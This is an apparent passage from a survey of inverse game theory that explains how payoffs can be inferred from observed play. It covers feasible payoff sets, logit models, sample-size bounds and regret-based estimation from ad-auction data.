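One way to reduce the ambiguity is to assume that the payoffs have fewer unknowns. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) gives a common form of this assumption, in which a player's payoff is a weighted sum of known features of the joint action, so the observer has to find only the weights. For a driver, the features might be travel time and fuel.

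In the version that Kuleshov and Schrijvers analyse, each joint action triggers some outcomes from a known list, and a player's payoff is the sum of the values of those outcomes. This can greatly reduce the number of values to estimate. Twenty players with two actions each have 1,048,576 joint actions, but if a player's payoff depends only on the actions of that player and three neighbours, 16 values describe it. For this and several other common types of game, Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that a linear program can find values that explain an observed equilibrium in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. Nobody knows a comparably fast method for computing a Nash equilibrium.

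To exclude the all-zero solution, they require a player's values to add up to 1. In the park, this turns the prizes into 0.6 and 0.4. The total of 1 is a convention and doesn't show how much the poacher earns. When payoffs depend on neighbours, the requirement still allows a trivial solution, because equal values for all outcomes satisfy every inequality and can add up to 1. Kuleshov and Schrijvers suggest avoiding this by choosing the non-negative values with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is spread. But equal values have the highest entropy, so this rule would select the solution they want to avoid.

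Known features work best where the structure is physical, as with a road map. But a wrong feature gives a wrong answer with no warning. Suppose rangers in the North also confiscate equipment worth 2 to the poacher. The patrol's equilibrium share there falls to 50%, and an observer who still assumes that capture is worth 0 everywhere will wrongly conclude that the two prizes are equal.

Learning the structure along with the values is much harder. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that this problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. It is NP-hard even when each observed game has only three candidate structures.

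Even with known features, several sets of values may fit the observed actions, so the analyst needs a rule for picking one. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in a different paper also called *Inverse Game Theory*, use the incentre, a point well inside the set of consistent values. Their method outperformed earlier ones in price competition, traffic networks and aggregative games, where a player's payoff depends on the others only through a total such as overall demand. A central point is a sensible compromise, but the players' behaviour gives no reason to think the true payoffs lie there.

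#### Maximum entropy

Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2018) point out in *Computational Rationalization* that once the analyst rules out the trivial solution, there may be no payoffs left that make the observed behaviour optimal, because real players make mistakes. They therefore set out to predict behaviour and treat payoffs as a means to that end.

Waugh and colleagues' method starts from the features of each player's payoff, such as minutes and litres of fuel. It calculates how each possible deviation, such as "take the back road whenever you would have taken the highway", would have changed these features on average. It then allows only probability distributions over joint actions that have no more regret than the observed behaviour, whatever the weights on the features. This requirement reduces to a set of linear constraints. Among the distributions that satisfy them, the method selects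 the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out. They show that this choice minimises the worst-case *log loss*, a penalty for assigning a low probability to what actually happens.

The calculation also produces weights on the features, which an analyst can interpret as utilities. But each deviation has its own weights, and these may differ between deviations, so the analyst cannot always combine them into one payoff function.

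The researchers simulated seven drivers with four routes each, which makes more than 16,000 possible joint actions. Their method predicted almost as well from 16 observations as it did from larger samples. A smoothed count of past joint actions overtook it only after 10,000 observations. They then changed the game and predicted behaviour without new observations. The table gives the log loss (lower is better), which was about 6.8 for uniform guessing and about 2.7 for the true behaviour.

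| Change to the game | Logistic regression | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A new highway | 4.177 | 3.093 |
| An additional driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
| Drivers care more about fuel | 3.498 | 3.137 |
| Construction on the main road | 3.345 | 2.965 |

Maximum entropy had a smaller advantage on data from real decisions. In a laboratory game, four students decided in each round whether to enter a market that paid less the more of them entered. With expected payoff as the only feature, maximum entropy beat logistic regression at every sample size. When both methods also used summaries of earlier rounds, the gap narrowed, and logistic regression did better on small samples.

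The last test used 2,205 quarterly observations of six hotel chains in 40 Texas counties, where each chain could open a hotel, close one or do nothing. Compared with a method that ignored all features of the counties, logistic regression reduced the log loss by 2.6%, a single-player version of maximum entropy by 4.3%, and the full method by 6.3%. All three were equally good at predicting whether any chain would act. The full method was better at predicting which chain would act, which competition between the chains should influence. Because the chains' true payoffs are unknown, the result supports the method's predictions but not any particular estimate of what a hotel is worth.

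Waugh and colleagues also extend the method to settings where a game is drawn at random before each round and the players see which one it is before they act. Rain, for example, may slow some routes and close others. The observer must record the draw along with the joint action. The features differ between games but the weights stay the same, so the method averages regret over the draws and can predict play in games that have never come up. In the park, this would apply only if the poacher could see whether a herd had arrived before choosing an area. Otherwise, the choice could depend only on the average prize.

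Maximum entropy works best when observations are few and the aim is prediction. It is a less direct way to learn what the players value.

#### One consistent pair of payoffs and equilibrium

*Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* treats the search for payoffs as a contest between two algorithms. One looks for the deviations from the observed strategies that would bring the players the largest total gain. The other adjusts the payoffs to make that gain as small as possible. If the gain falls to zero, the observed strategies are an equilibrium under those payoffs. For a broad class of games, including all those with finitely many players and actions, the algorithms find an approximate solution in polynomial time.

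Often the observer sees only samples of play or summaries such as total demand, not the strategies themselves. The algorithm then searches for both the payoffs and an equilibrium under those payoffs that would reproduce the observations on average. This problem is harder because it includes finding an equilibrium. The guarantee is also weaker, since the search may stop at a solution that small adjustments cannot improve but that is not the best overall.

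The researchers tested the basic method on 500 artificial games of each kind, with known parameters. In the market games, buyers with limited budgets choose among goods, and their "types" are the values they place on them. In the Cournot and Bertrand games, two firms choose quantities or prices. The last column gives the players' total regret at the observed equilibrium under the estimated payoffs.

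| Game | Unknown parameters | True parameters recovered | Average total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market, linear utility | Budgets | 100% | 0.0018 |
| Market, linear utility | Budgets and types | 12% | 0.0119 |
| Market, Cobb–Douglas utility | Budgets | 100% | 0.0004 |
| Market, Cobb–Douglas utility | Budgets and types | 99.6% | 0.0004 |
| Market, Leontief utility | Budgets | 36.8% | 0.2240 |
| Market, Leontief utility | Budgets and types | 1% | 0.1949 |
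| Cournot | Payoff parameters | 95.2% | 0.0000 |
| Bertrand | Payoff parameters | 78% | 0.0011 |

The linear market shows the identification problem. When both budgets and types were unknown, the estimated payoffs explained the observed equilibrium almost perfectly but matched the true payoffs in only 12% of games. Estimation in the Leontief markets, where buyers need goods in fixed proportions, had a further problem, because the payoffs have sharp corners that the algorithm handles badly. It often found no payoffs that explained the observed equilibrium well.

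The researchers also modelled the Spanish electricity market as a game between resellers and consumers. They fitted the model to hourly prices and total demand, and its squared error in predicting prices was half that of ARIMA, a standard time-series method. According to the paper, however, the training data ran to the end of 2018 and the test data began in January 2018. If so, the comparison partly measures how well the models fit prices they were trained on.

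A consistent pair is useful when an analyst needs a working model to make predictions. But another pair may fit the same data equally well and lead to different predictions once the rules change, and an analyst who computes only one pair won't see this.

#### The whole feasible payoff set

The *feasible payoff set* contains every payoff function that is consistent with the observed behaviour under the stated assumption about the players. For the poacher, if capture is worth 0 and no prize exceeds 12 on average, the set is a line segment from prizes of 0 and 0 to prizes of 12 and 8.

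Some questions have the same answer everywhere in this set. For example, the northern prize is one and a half times the southern at every point except zero. The answer to other questions depends on which point is the true one. Suppose the park wants to know whether the poacher would give up hunting for a job that pays 3 a day. The poacher would take the job, because poaching earns 2.4 on average. But the observer cannot tell, because average earnings are 0.4 times the northern prize, and across the set they range from 0 to 4.8.

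Ziani (2017), in *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations*, shows how to compute such sets when the payoffs shift somewhat between observations, as they do on a road network with accidents and roadworks. Ziani assumes only that the shifts stay within known limits, whereas econometricians often assume that they know the shifts' probability distribution. The method also computes the set's diameter, the distance between its two most different games. If the diameter is small, any game in the set is close to the true one. An analyst can also test an assumption about the players' interests by checking whether the set contains a game that fits it, such as a zero-sum game.

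With actions alone, the set always contains the game in which all payoffs are equal. Ziani's method can exclude games that are too close to this one, but the stricter the exclusion, the worse the remaining games may fit. The diameter becomes more useful if the observer also learns each player's average payoff in every equilibrium, such as drivers' average time in traffic. Under certain conditions on the observed equilibria, this extra information is enough to recover the game accurately.

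Reporting the whole set of payoffs consistent with the observed actions avoids false precision, and it is enough when every member of the set gives the same answer to the analyst's question. If the answers differ, the analyst needs another assumption or more informative data.

### What imperfect choices reveal

The actions of perfectly rational players don't reveal the size of their payoffs, because these players respond the same way to a small advantage and a large one. The actions of players who make mistakes can reveal more if large mistakes are rarer than small ones. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) studies games in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds, as in the model where rangers announce their patrols. Similar problems are intractable when the second player is perfectly rational, but imperfect rationality makes efficient learning possible.

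The usual model of imperfect choice is *logit response*. Write U(a) for the player's expected payoff from action a, averaged over what the others do, so that U(a) = Σ P(s)·u(a, s). The player chooses a with probability

P(a) = exp(ηU(a)) / Σ exp(ηU(b))

where the sum runs over all the player's actions b. The number η is the *precision*. At η = 0 the player chooses at random, and as η grows the player comes closer to always taking the best action. If all players respond to one another in this way, they are in a *quantal response equilibrium*.

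To recover payoffs, the observer divides the probability of one action by that of another. The sums cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

log [P(a) / P(b)] = η · [U(a) − U(b)]

The left-hand side comes directly from the record. It equals the precision times the difference in expected payoff.

Suppose the patrol tosses a coin each day to choose between North and South. A perfectly rational poacher would always hunt in the North, and the observer would learn only that the northern prize is at least as large as the southern. A logit poacher with a precision of 1 expects a payoff of 3 in the North and 2 in the South, and goes North on about 73% of days. The log-odds are log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. If the observer knows that the precision is 1 and that capture is worth 0, then 0.5x − 0.5y = 1, where x and y are the northern and southern prizes, so the northern prize is larger by 2.

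The observer now has an amount instead of a ratio, but much remains hidden, including any part of the payoff that the poacher's choice cannot affect. Suppose the poacher gained an extra 100 on every day that the patrol spent in the North, wherever the poacher hunted. Both expected payoffs would rise by 50 and the poacher's choices would stay the same, so no record of actions could reveal the extra gain.

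Joint actions also reveal only the product of a player's precision and the size of the payoffs. A poacher with a precision of 0.5 and prizes of 12 and 8 behaves exactly like one with a precision of 1 and prizes of 6 and 4, so an observer can't distinguish a careless player with a lot at stake from a careful one with little at stake. An observer who assumes half the true precision will estimate every payoff difference at twice its true size.

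Finally, the observer learns only about average payoffs, not the individual payoffs that make them up. Prizes of 12 and 10 fit the 73% as well as prizes of 6 and 4, because both pairs differ by 2. In general, if a player has m actions and the opponent has n, the observer has m − 1 equations for the player's m × n payoffs. A change in the patrol's strategy would weight the same payoffs differently and so provide a new equation, which is why some experiments vary one player's behaviour.

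Because there are fewer equations than unknown payoffs, the logit model can fit any mixture in which every action occurs, as long as the payoffs are unrestricted. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that players choose according to the model. The model can be tested only by restricting the payoffs or using observations from several situations.

#### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, a single table describes both players' payoffs, so the observer can use both players' choices to estimate it. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study this estimation problem in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, for players who both respond by the logit rule. If the players have m and n actions, their log-odds give m − 1 and n − 1 equations, for a total of m + n − 2. Two players with six actions each provide ten equations for a table of 36 numbers, so the observer cannot recover the table without placing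 restrictions on it.

Liao and colleagues assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of d known features and that the observer knows the precision. The weights are then unique if and only if the matrix of coefficients in these equations has rank d, meaning that it has exactly d linearly independent rows. This requires d to be at most m + n − 2, but having enough equations does not guarantee it. If two features always change by the same amount when the players' averages change, their weights cannot be separated, however many equations there are.

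Their method has three steps.

1. Estimate each player's probabilities from the frequencies in the record.
2. Put these estimates into the linear equations.
3. If the rank condition holds, find the weights that fit the equations best by least squares. If it fails, keep all weights that fit them within a set tolerance and do not exceed a set size.

As the record grows, the set in the last step converges to the true feasible set. The limit on size is needed because the set would otherwise be unbounded.

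The researchers tested this on simulated games with between 1,000 and a million observations, repeating each test 100 times. The first game had four actions for one player, six for the other, and two unknown weights. The weights were identifiable, and the errors in the weights and the payoffs shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. The second game had six actions for each player and six unknown weights. Its ten equations might have been enough to identify the weights, but the rank condition failed, so the estimated payoffs did not necessarily approach the true ones, however many observations there were. The equilibrium the researchers calculated from those payoffs still converged on the true one.

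They found a similar pattern in games where the situation changes at each step depending on earlier actions. Here the observer must also estimate how likely each change is, to separate an action's immediate reward from its effect on later rewards. As the number of observations rose from 10,000 to 100,000, the error in predicted behaviour fell by 66%, close to the 68% that the square-root rule implies. The error in the rewards fell by only 41%, mostly before 50,000 observations.

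Accurate predictions of present behaviour are therefore weak evidence that an estimate of payoffs is correct, and a wrong estimate can give wrong predictions when the rules change. In the park, prizes of 3 and 2 imply the same equilibrium as prizes of 6 and 4. If the true prizes were 6 and 4 and rangers in the North began to confiscate equipment worth 2, the patrol would guard the North 50% of the time, but an estimate of 3 and 2 would predict 43%.

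The players in all these simulations also followed the logit rule exactly, and the algorithm had their features and precision as inputs. Observers of real players have to choose the features themselves and get the precision from another source.

### Own reward or concern for others

So far, a player's payoff has been a single number, whatever the reasons behind it. But people often care about what happens to others. When a cook hands an ingredient to a colleague, the cook may want the colleague to succeed or may dislike chopping. Both explanations predict this action, but they differ on what the cook will do with another colleague.

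Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, divide each player's payoff into two parts. In a group of n players, player i's payoff is

own reward + λᵢ × (average reward of the other n − 1 players)

The number λᵢ is the player's level of altruism. It is 0 for a selfish player, positive for one who wants the others to do well, and negative for one who wants them to do badly. If everyone in the group has a level of −1, the game is zero-sum.

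Observing one group is not enough to separate a player's own rewards from their altruism. If the observer overestimates a cook's altruism, a lower estimate of the cook's own rewards, or a different estimate of the colleague's, can leave the predicted behaviour unchanged. The same adjustment no longer works when the cook has a new colleague who wants different things.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a version of this idea for logit players. If the observer sees each player in two different groups, and the players behave differently enough between them, the record determines every altruism level exactly and every player's own rewards up to a constant. A rank condition, loosely similar to the one for zero-sum games, specifies how much the behavior must differ. In two-player games, three people are enough, because they can form three pairs, with each person in two of them.

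The theorem requires the observer to know the precision, but the researchers also propose methods for cases where it is unknown. Their preferred method first estimates the players' strategies from the record, then gives more weight to rewards and altruism levels under which those strategies are close to logit responses. It does not require the players to be in an exact equilibrium.

They tested it on random simulated games with three players, drawing the groups from four available players. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, the error in estimated altruism was 0.024 when the record covered several groups and 0.352 when it covered one group for the same total time. A rival method that assumes exact logit equilibrium did fairly well even with one group. Its error was 0.059, against 0.040 with several groups, but it had the advantage that the simulated players were in logit equilibrium.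 The rival method became less reliable in games with four players.

In a second test, three simulated cooks, all selfish or slightly hostile to one another, shared a kitchen in pairs. The researchers estimated the cooks' own rewards and used them to build an artificial partner with any chosen level of altruism. With records of all three pairs, the partner behaved almost exactly like one built from the true rewards. When the researchers used an existing method that learned from a single pair, raising the partner's intended altruism did not help, and sometimes harmed, the cook it worked with.

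The method assumes that the players know one another's rewards and that each player is equally altruistic towards everyone. But a real cook may help a friend and obstruct a rival. Each new partner then adds an unknown level of altruism as well as new observations, so the theorem no longer guarantees that comparing groups will separate the cook's concern for others from the cook's own rewards.

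## How many observed actions an estimate needs

A real record gives only frequencies, which differ slightly from the players' true probabilities, so a feasible payoff set built from them is slightly wrong too. Barbara and colleagues calculate how many rounds are needed to make this error small. They consider two players with n actions each, who keep the same mixed strategies and choose independently of each other. The observer has an actions-only record.

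To estimate the payoffs, the observer counts how often each player took each action, puts these frequencies into the equilibrium inequalities in place of the true probabilities, and keeps every payoff table that satisfies them. Linear inequalities define the resulting set, so it is easy to check whether a given table belongs to it.

The paper uses losses between −1 and 1, which players try to keep small. Reversing the sign turns them into payoffs on the same scale. Subtracting 6 from each of the park's payoffs and dividing by 6 puts them on this scale, so 0 becomes −1 and 12 becomes 1. An error of 0.1 on the paper's scale is 0.6 in the park's units.

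### When two payoff sets are close

Barbara and colleagues measure the error by the *Hausdorff distance*. Two sets are within ε of each other if, for every payoff table in either set, the other set contains a table whose corresponding entries all differ from it by at most ε. The condition has to hold in both directions because otherwise an estimate that contained every possible table would count as perfect.

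Suppose the patrol guards the North on 60% of days, but on 62% of the recorded days. As before, capture is worth 0 and prizes are capped at 12. The true set then runs from prizes of 0 and 0 to prizes of 12 and 8, while the estimated set runs from 0 and 0 to 12 and 7.35. The distance between the two sets is the gap between their upper ends, about 0.65.

*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) had already used this measure for a single decision-maker. The measure guarantees that every table has a close match, but doesn't identify which table that is. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) proposes a stricter measure for the same problem, which compares the rewards that two estimates assign to the same parameters.

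Barbara and colleagues recommend estimating the whole set first and adding further restrictions later. However, an estimated set that is accurate as a whole can become inaccurate once the observer restricts it. Suppose the observer learns that the northern prize is at least one and a half times the southern, which is true of every table in the true set. If the record showed the patrol in the North on 59% of days, the estimated ratio is only 1.44, and only the all-zero table in the estimated set meets the condition.

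Zero-sum games raised a similar problem. The researchers found no simple way to reduce an accurate general set to an accurate zero-sum set, so they analysed the two cases separately and obtained the same rates for both. For single decision-makers, Metelli and colleagues give three common restrictions under which a tiny error in the estimated environment can drastically change the feasible set.

### Rare actions and absent actions

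The main obstacle appears even with two actions, as in the earlier example of the permanent ranger post in the North. One poacher always hunts in the South, and a second does too, except for a one-in-a-million chance each day of going North.

In an exact equilibrium, every action a player uses, however rarely, must have the highest payoff available, while an unused action can have any payoff up to that. The first poacher never goes North, so the guarded North can have any payoff up to that of the unguarded South. The second sometimes goes North, so the two payoffs must be equal.

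These sets are far apart. A table with −1 for the guarded North and 1 for the unguarded South fits the first poacher. The closest table that fits the second has 0 for both, a distance of 1, or half the scale. Yet the two poachers' records over 100,000 days will usually look the same, because the second has a 90% chance of never going North in that time. Barbara and colleagues prove that any method that is right 95% of the time in both cases needs at least 1.6 million rounds on average when the data come from the first poacher. If the second poacher goes North with a chance of one in a billion, the minimum rises to 1.6 billion. The problem is unlearnable if the observer cannot rule out arbitrarily small probabilities, because no finite record would be long enough.

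Assuming exact equilibrium also lets a single mistake distort the estimate. If a poacher gets lost once and walks into the guarded North, capture is estimated to be worth as much as a successful hunt. Under the logit model with a precision of 1, by contrast, an action that a player takes once in a million rounds is estimated to be worse than the alternative by about 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. Liao and colleagues use the logit model, which gives every action a positive probability, so they don't have to decide whether an unseen action is rare or never taken.

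### A minimum probability for every action

One repair is to assume that neither player uses any action with a probability between zero and some known minimum π. Metelli and colleagues had made the same assumption for single decision-makers. If δ is the acceptable chance of failure, the number of rounds then grows in proportion to

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε²

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The first term reflects the rounds it takes to see every action that the players use, and the second reflects the rounds it takes to estimate the frequencies well enough.

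With n = 10, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the second term is about 1,300. The first is about 300 if the minimum probability is 1%, and about 3 million if it is one in a million.

Once the observer knows which actions the players use, small errors in the frequencies lead only to small errors in the payoffs. Suppose both players are in the park's original equilibrium, but the observer records the patrol in the North on 58% of days instead of 60%. At the recorded frequencies and the true prizes of 6 and 4, the poacher would expect 2.52 in the North and 2.32 in the South, so the true table no longer fits. Subtracting 0.2 from both northern payoffs makes the two areas equal again, so a table within 0.2 of the true one fits the record. The general proof makes the same kind of adjustment for any number of actions, and shrinks the table slightly to keep it within the scale. It shows that the poacher's payoffs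 never need to move by more than four times the total error in the patrol's frequencies.

We cannot confirm the assumption behind this fix from the observed actions, because an action that never appears may never be played, or may be played less often than the assumed minimum.

### Tolerance for small mistakes

The other fix is to assume only an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than α by switching. If a player with two actions uses the worse one with probability π, and its payoff is d lower than that of the better one, the player loses πd per round on average. The assumption therefore requires πd ≤ α.

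For the poacher who goes North once in a million days, d is at most 2, the width of the scale, so the average loss is at most two millionths. If α is 0.01, this loss is well within the limit, and the guarded North can be as bad as the scale allows, just as it can for the poacher who never goes there. The two feasible sets are almost the same, so the observer no longer needs to tell the poachers apart.

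The number of rounds now grows in proportion to

(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α)

With the same n, δ and ε as before, the estimate needs 1,300/α observed pairs of actions, which is 13,000 at α = 0.1 and 130,000 at α = 0.01. At one pair per day, collecting 130,000 would take 356 years.

A small tolerance α requires many observations because the observer has to estimate the probabilities of some rare actions precisely. At α = 0.01, a player can use an action that is worse by the full 2 with a probability of up to 0.5%. If the probability is 0.65%, the action can be worse by at most 1.54. The feasible sets for these two probabilities are 0.23 apart, so no single estimate can be within 0.1 of both, and the observer has to determine which probability is correct. The expected counts in 1,000 rounds are 5 and 6.5, but such counts typically vary by more than 2 by chance, which is more than the difference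 between them. If α is ten times smaller, both probabilities are too, and it takes 10,000 rounds to get the same expected counts.

A larger tolerance requires fewer rounds but enlarges the feasible set. Suppose the park's players choose actions at their equilibrium frequencies, capture is worth 0 and the northern prize is worth 6. With α = 0.01, which is 0.06 in the park's units, the southern prize can be anything from 3.8 to 4.2. With α = 0.1, it can be anything from 2 to 6. The observer then needs only a tenth as many rounds, but can no longer be sure that the northern prize is larger.

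An observer can choose a tolerance even if the players are in exact equilibrium, because every exact equilibrium is also an approximate one. The tolerance enlarges the set of possible payoffs, which still contains the true payoffs.

### Why the simple estimator is hard to beat

Any method must distinguish the two probabilities above, so the pair gives a lower limit for every method. To show that the limit also grows with the number of actions, Barbara and colleagues construct a family of strategies in which many rare actions are each slightly more or slightly less likely. The family's size grows exponentially with n, and a correct method must distinguish all its members.

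It remains to show that the simple estimator needs no more rounds than this limit, apart from a constant. If the true strategies are an approximate equilibrium under some payoff table, a player's possible gain from switching may still come out slightly above α at the recorded frequencies. Multiplying all the player's payoffs by a number just below 1 brings the gain back to α, so a nearby table fits the recorded frequencies. If α is 0.01 and the gain comes out at 0.011, the multiplier is about 0.91 and no payoff moves by more than about 0.09. If α is 0.1 and the gain comes out at 0.101, no payoff moves by more than 0.01. The same error of 0.001 in the gain can therefore move payoffs about nine times as far at the smaller tolerance.

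Errors in observed frequencies shrink with the square root of the number of rounds, so a crude calculation would put α² in the denominator and turn the 130,000 into 13 million. A more careful calculation removes one of the two factors of α by considering which actions can cause large errors. In an approximate equilibrium, players seldom use actions that are much worse than the best one, and the frequencies of rare actions have small absolute errors. After 10,000 rounds, the observed frequency of an action played 50% of the time is typically off by 0.5 percentage points, while that of one played 0.5% of the time is off by only 0.07 points.

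Another term accounts for actions that the players use but that by chance do not appear in the record. It affects the rate only when the observer accepts an error larger than roughly 1/√n.

### From rates to sample sizes

An analyst could not rely on any of these figures as a sample size, because they leave out the constants. For n = 10, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the formula in the proof guarantees success with about 87 billion rounds. The explicit lower limit, which comes from a game with two actions, is only about 900 rounds. For exact equilibria with a minimum probability of 1%, the corresponding guarantee requires about 15 million rounds.

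An estimate probably needs far fewer rounds than the guarantees require, since proofs of this kind add up worst cases at every step. But Barbara and colleagues report no simulations to measure the difference. Their rates also describe the hardest games of a given size, and they don't show how much less data an easier game needs. The results are most useful for comparisons. For example, halving the error takes four times as many rounds, as does cutting the tolerance to a quarter.

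An analyst who needs one workable payoff function rather than the whole set can use a method designed for imperfect data. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, 2026) describes a method that selects the payoffs under which the players could have gained least in total by deviating from their observed actions. In a model of firms competing across a network, the method stayed accurate when the observations were noisy and inconsistent, while an earlier family of methods produced degenerate estimates.

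### Games and players that the rates do not cover

The theorems apply to games with two players and finitely many actions. They don't cover firms that can set any price, or games with three or more players, where each inequality involves the action frequencies of more than one opponent.

They also require the two players to choose independently, so the observer has to estimate n frequencies for each player, or 20 in all when n is 10. In a correlated equilibrium, the observer instead has to estimate how often each of the 100 pairs of actions occurs. Barbara and colleagues leave that case to future work.

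Finally, the players' strategies must stay fixed for the whole record, which excludes players who are still learning the game. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) infers payoff differences from players who keep adjusting their strategies, but its method requires a mediator who can pay the players, which an observer with only a record of past play cannot do.

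## Field data from players who are still learning

The estimates in the last two sections require players to keep to fixed strategies, in or near an equilibrium, which they seldom do in live markets. For example, a search engine auctions advertising space every time somebody types a query. Advertisers keep launching new ads, dropping weak ones and adjusting their bids, while the platform runs its own experiments. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, doubt that bids in such a market form an equilibrium, because advertisers would need correct beliefs about rivals who are also changing, and finding an equilibrium may take more calculation than they can do or more information than they have. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, adds that bids in frequent auctions often move in cycles and look like the output of algorithms.

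Nekipelov and colleagues therefore assume only that each player has low regret, meaning that over the whole record the player did not do much worse than the best fixed action would have done. Equilibrium players meet this standard, and so do many simple learning programs that have no information about their rivals. One such program, exponential weights, raises the probability of actions that would have earned more in the past. If it has ten actions and receives the payoff each would have earned after every round, its expected regret per round is at most about 10% of the payoff range after 1,000 rounds and 3% after 10,000. The observer doesn't need to know which program a player uses, or whether the player uses one.

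### From bids to values

In the ad auction, each advertiser bids an amount per click. The platform ranks the ads by the bid multiplied by a score for the ad, and higher positions attract more clicks. An advertiser pays only when somebody clicks, and the price is the lowest bid that would have kept the position. The unknown payoff is v, the value of one click to the advertiser. The advertiser's profit is v times the number of clicks, minus the cost of those clicks.

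An observer with the platform's records can rerun the auctions with a fixed bid b in place of the advertiser's actual bids, leaving everyone else's bids as they were. Write ΔP(b) for the resulting change in average clicks and ΔC(b) for the change in average cost. The advertiser's regret is at most ε if no fixed bid would have raised the average profit by more than ε:

v · ΔP(b) − ΔC(b) ≤ ε for every b

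The records supply ΔP and ΔC, leaving v and ε unknown. Each alternative bid gives one linear inequality in v and ε, so the pairs (v, ε) that satisfy every inequality form a convex set. This is a feasible payoff set with regret as an additional unknown.

Suppose the observer tests two alternatives to an advertiser's actual bids.

| | Clicks per day | Cost per day | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual bids | 100 | $90 | |
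| Fixed higher bid | 120 | $110 | 20v − 20 ≤ ε |
| Fixed lower bid | 70 | $54 | 36 − 30v ≤ ε |

The higher bid would have bought 20 more clicks at $1 each, so an advertiser with no regret must value a click at $1 or less. The lower bid would have saved $1.20 for each click lost, so that value must also be at least $1.20. No value satisfies both conditions, so the advertiser must have some regret. The smallest possible regret is $2.40 a day, at a value of $1.12 per click. At that value, the actual bids earn $22 a day, and either alternative would have earned $24.40. If the observer allows a regret of up to $6 a day, any value from $1.00 to $1.30 is possible, and at $12 the range is $0.80 to $1.60.

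The two inequalities conflict at zero regret because the advertiser's bids varied. Extra clicks normally become more expensive as a bid rises, so any given constant bid is the best one for some value of v. An advertiser who set a bid once and never changed it would therefore appear to have no regret, so an estimate of zero regret doesn't show that the advertiser chose the bid well.

In practice the observer may rerun only a sample of the auctions. Nekipelov and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated set shrinks roughly with the cube root of the sample size, and faster if clicks and costs change smoothly with the bid. At the slower rate, halving the error takes about eight times as many auctions. An earlier method that assumed equilibrium had almost the same rate, so the weaker assumption requires very little extra data.

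### Advertisers on Bing

Nekipelov and colleagues applied this method to one week of data from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They chose nine accounts in the same industry that changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, which suggests that software set the bids. An account contains many listings, each with its own ad, keyword and bid. For each listing, they found the value of a click that minimized regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. In the example above, this share is about 10%.

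Almost 30% of listings had practically no regret. Some had negative regret, which is possible because an advertiser who changes bids at the right moments can beat every fixed bid. The regret of the other listings was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%. Nekipelov and colleagues think that bidding had settled down in the first group and that many of the other advertisers were still learning, although a listing whose bid hardly changed would also fall into the first group.

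Bids averaged about 60% of the estimated value of a click. Bidders in this kind of auction are known to bid below value, so the direction of the result is plausible. For a few listings, the estimated value was lower than the average bid. The researchers suggest that the true value may have changed during the week, although the method assumes it is constant.

None of these estimates could be checked against the true values, because only the advertisers could know what a click was worth to them. If every estimate were a third too high, bids would average 80% of true value, and nothing in the study would show the error.

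A later study, Noti and Syrgkanis's *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (2020), checked value estimates indirectly by using them to predict bids. From two weeks of Bing data on several thousand bidders, they estimated each bidder's value per click. They combined it with a learning rule under which a bidder moves the bid a small step in the direction that would have raised the last hour's profit. Their value estimate was a weighted average that favours values with low regret. Nisan and Noti had tried this method in experiments with known values in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017). The single value with the smallest regret was a less stable estimate.

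The table gives the average error in predicted bids as a percentage of the actual bid, excluding extreme cases. In the first test, the researchers predicted the last tenth of each bidder's record. In the second, they trained the methods on night-time bids, then predicted bids on days when the bidder bid clearly more.

| Method | Similar conditions | Night to day |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rule with estimated value | 12.0% | 16.5% |
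| Best response to the previous hour | 27.4% | 19.7% |
| Random forest on past bids | 10.4% | 20.3% |
| Prophet, a forecasting program | 11.4% | 19.1% |

Past bids were enough to predict later ones when conditions stayed similar. When bids rose, the learning rule predicted better because it also used current prices and click counts. This is evidence that the bidders respond to profit roughly as the model assumes. It is weaker evidence for the estimated values, because the test covers the values and the learning rule together, and an error in one could partly offset an error in the other.

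### Other markets

Hartline restates the method for any repeated auction in which the observer knows the allocation and payment rules. Hartline's point estimate is the value that minimizes regret measured in money rather than as a share of profit. If the observer can work out what every alternative bid would have brought, the set of consistent pairs is exact for that record, with no sampling error. If the observer sees only the results of the actions players took, the players must sometimes have tried the alternatives, and the observer must know how likely they were to do so.

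Requiring low *swap regret* can narrow the set of values consistent with the data. Swap regret is how much a player would have gained by replacing every instance of one action with another, such as bidding $1.20 every time the actual bid was $1. This standard is stricter than low ordinary regret, so the observer has to believe that the players learn well enough to meet it.

*Estimation of Games under No Regret* (Lomys and Magnolfi, 2024) extends the approach beyond auctions. If all players' regret vanishes over time, the average frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*, in which nobody would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. These conditions restrict the possible payoffs in any repeated game, and they yield a set of payoffs instead of a single estimate. Lomys and Magnolfi decide how much regret to allow in a record of a given length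 by using proven limits on how quickly the regret of standard learning algorithms must fall.

They applied the method to the largest sellers on Swappa, an online marketplace for used smartphones, and estimated average markups of $21 to $51 per phone. They did not know the sellers' costs, so they could not check these estimates against true values either.

### Scoring payoffs by what players could have gained

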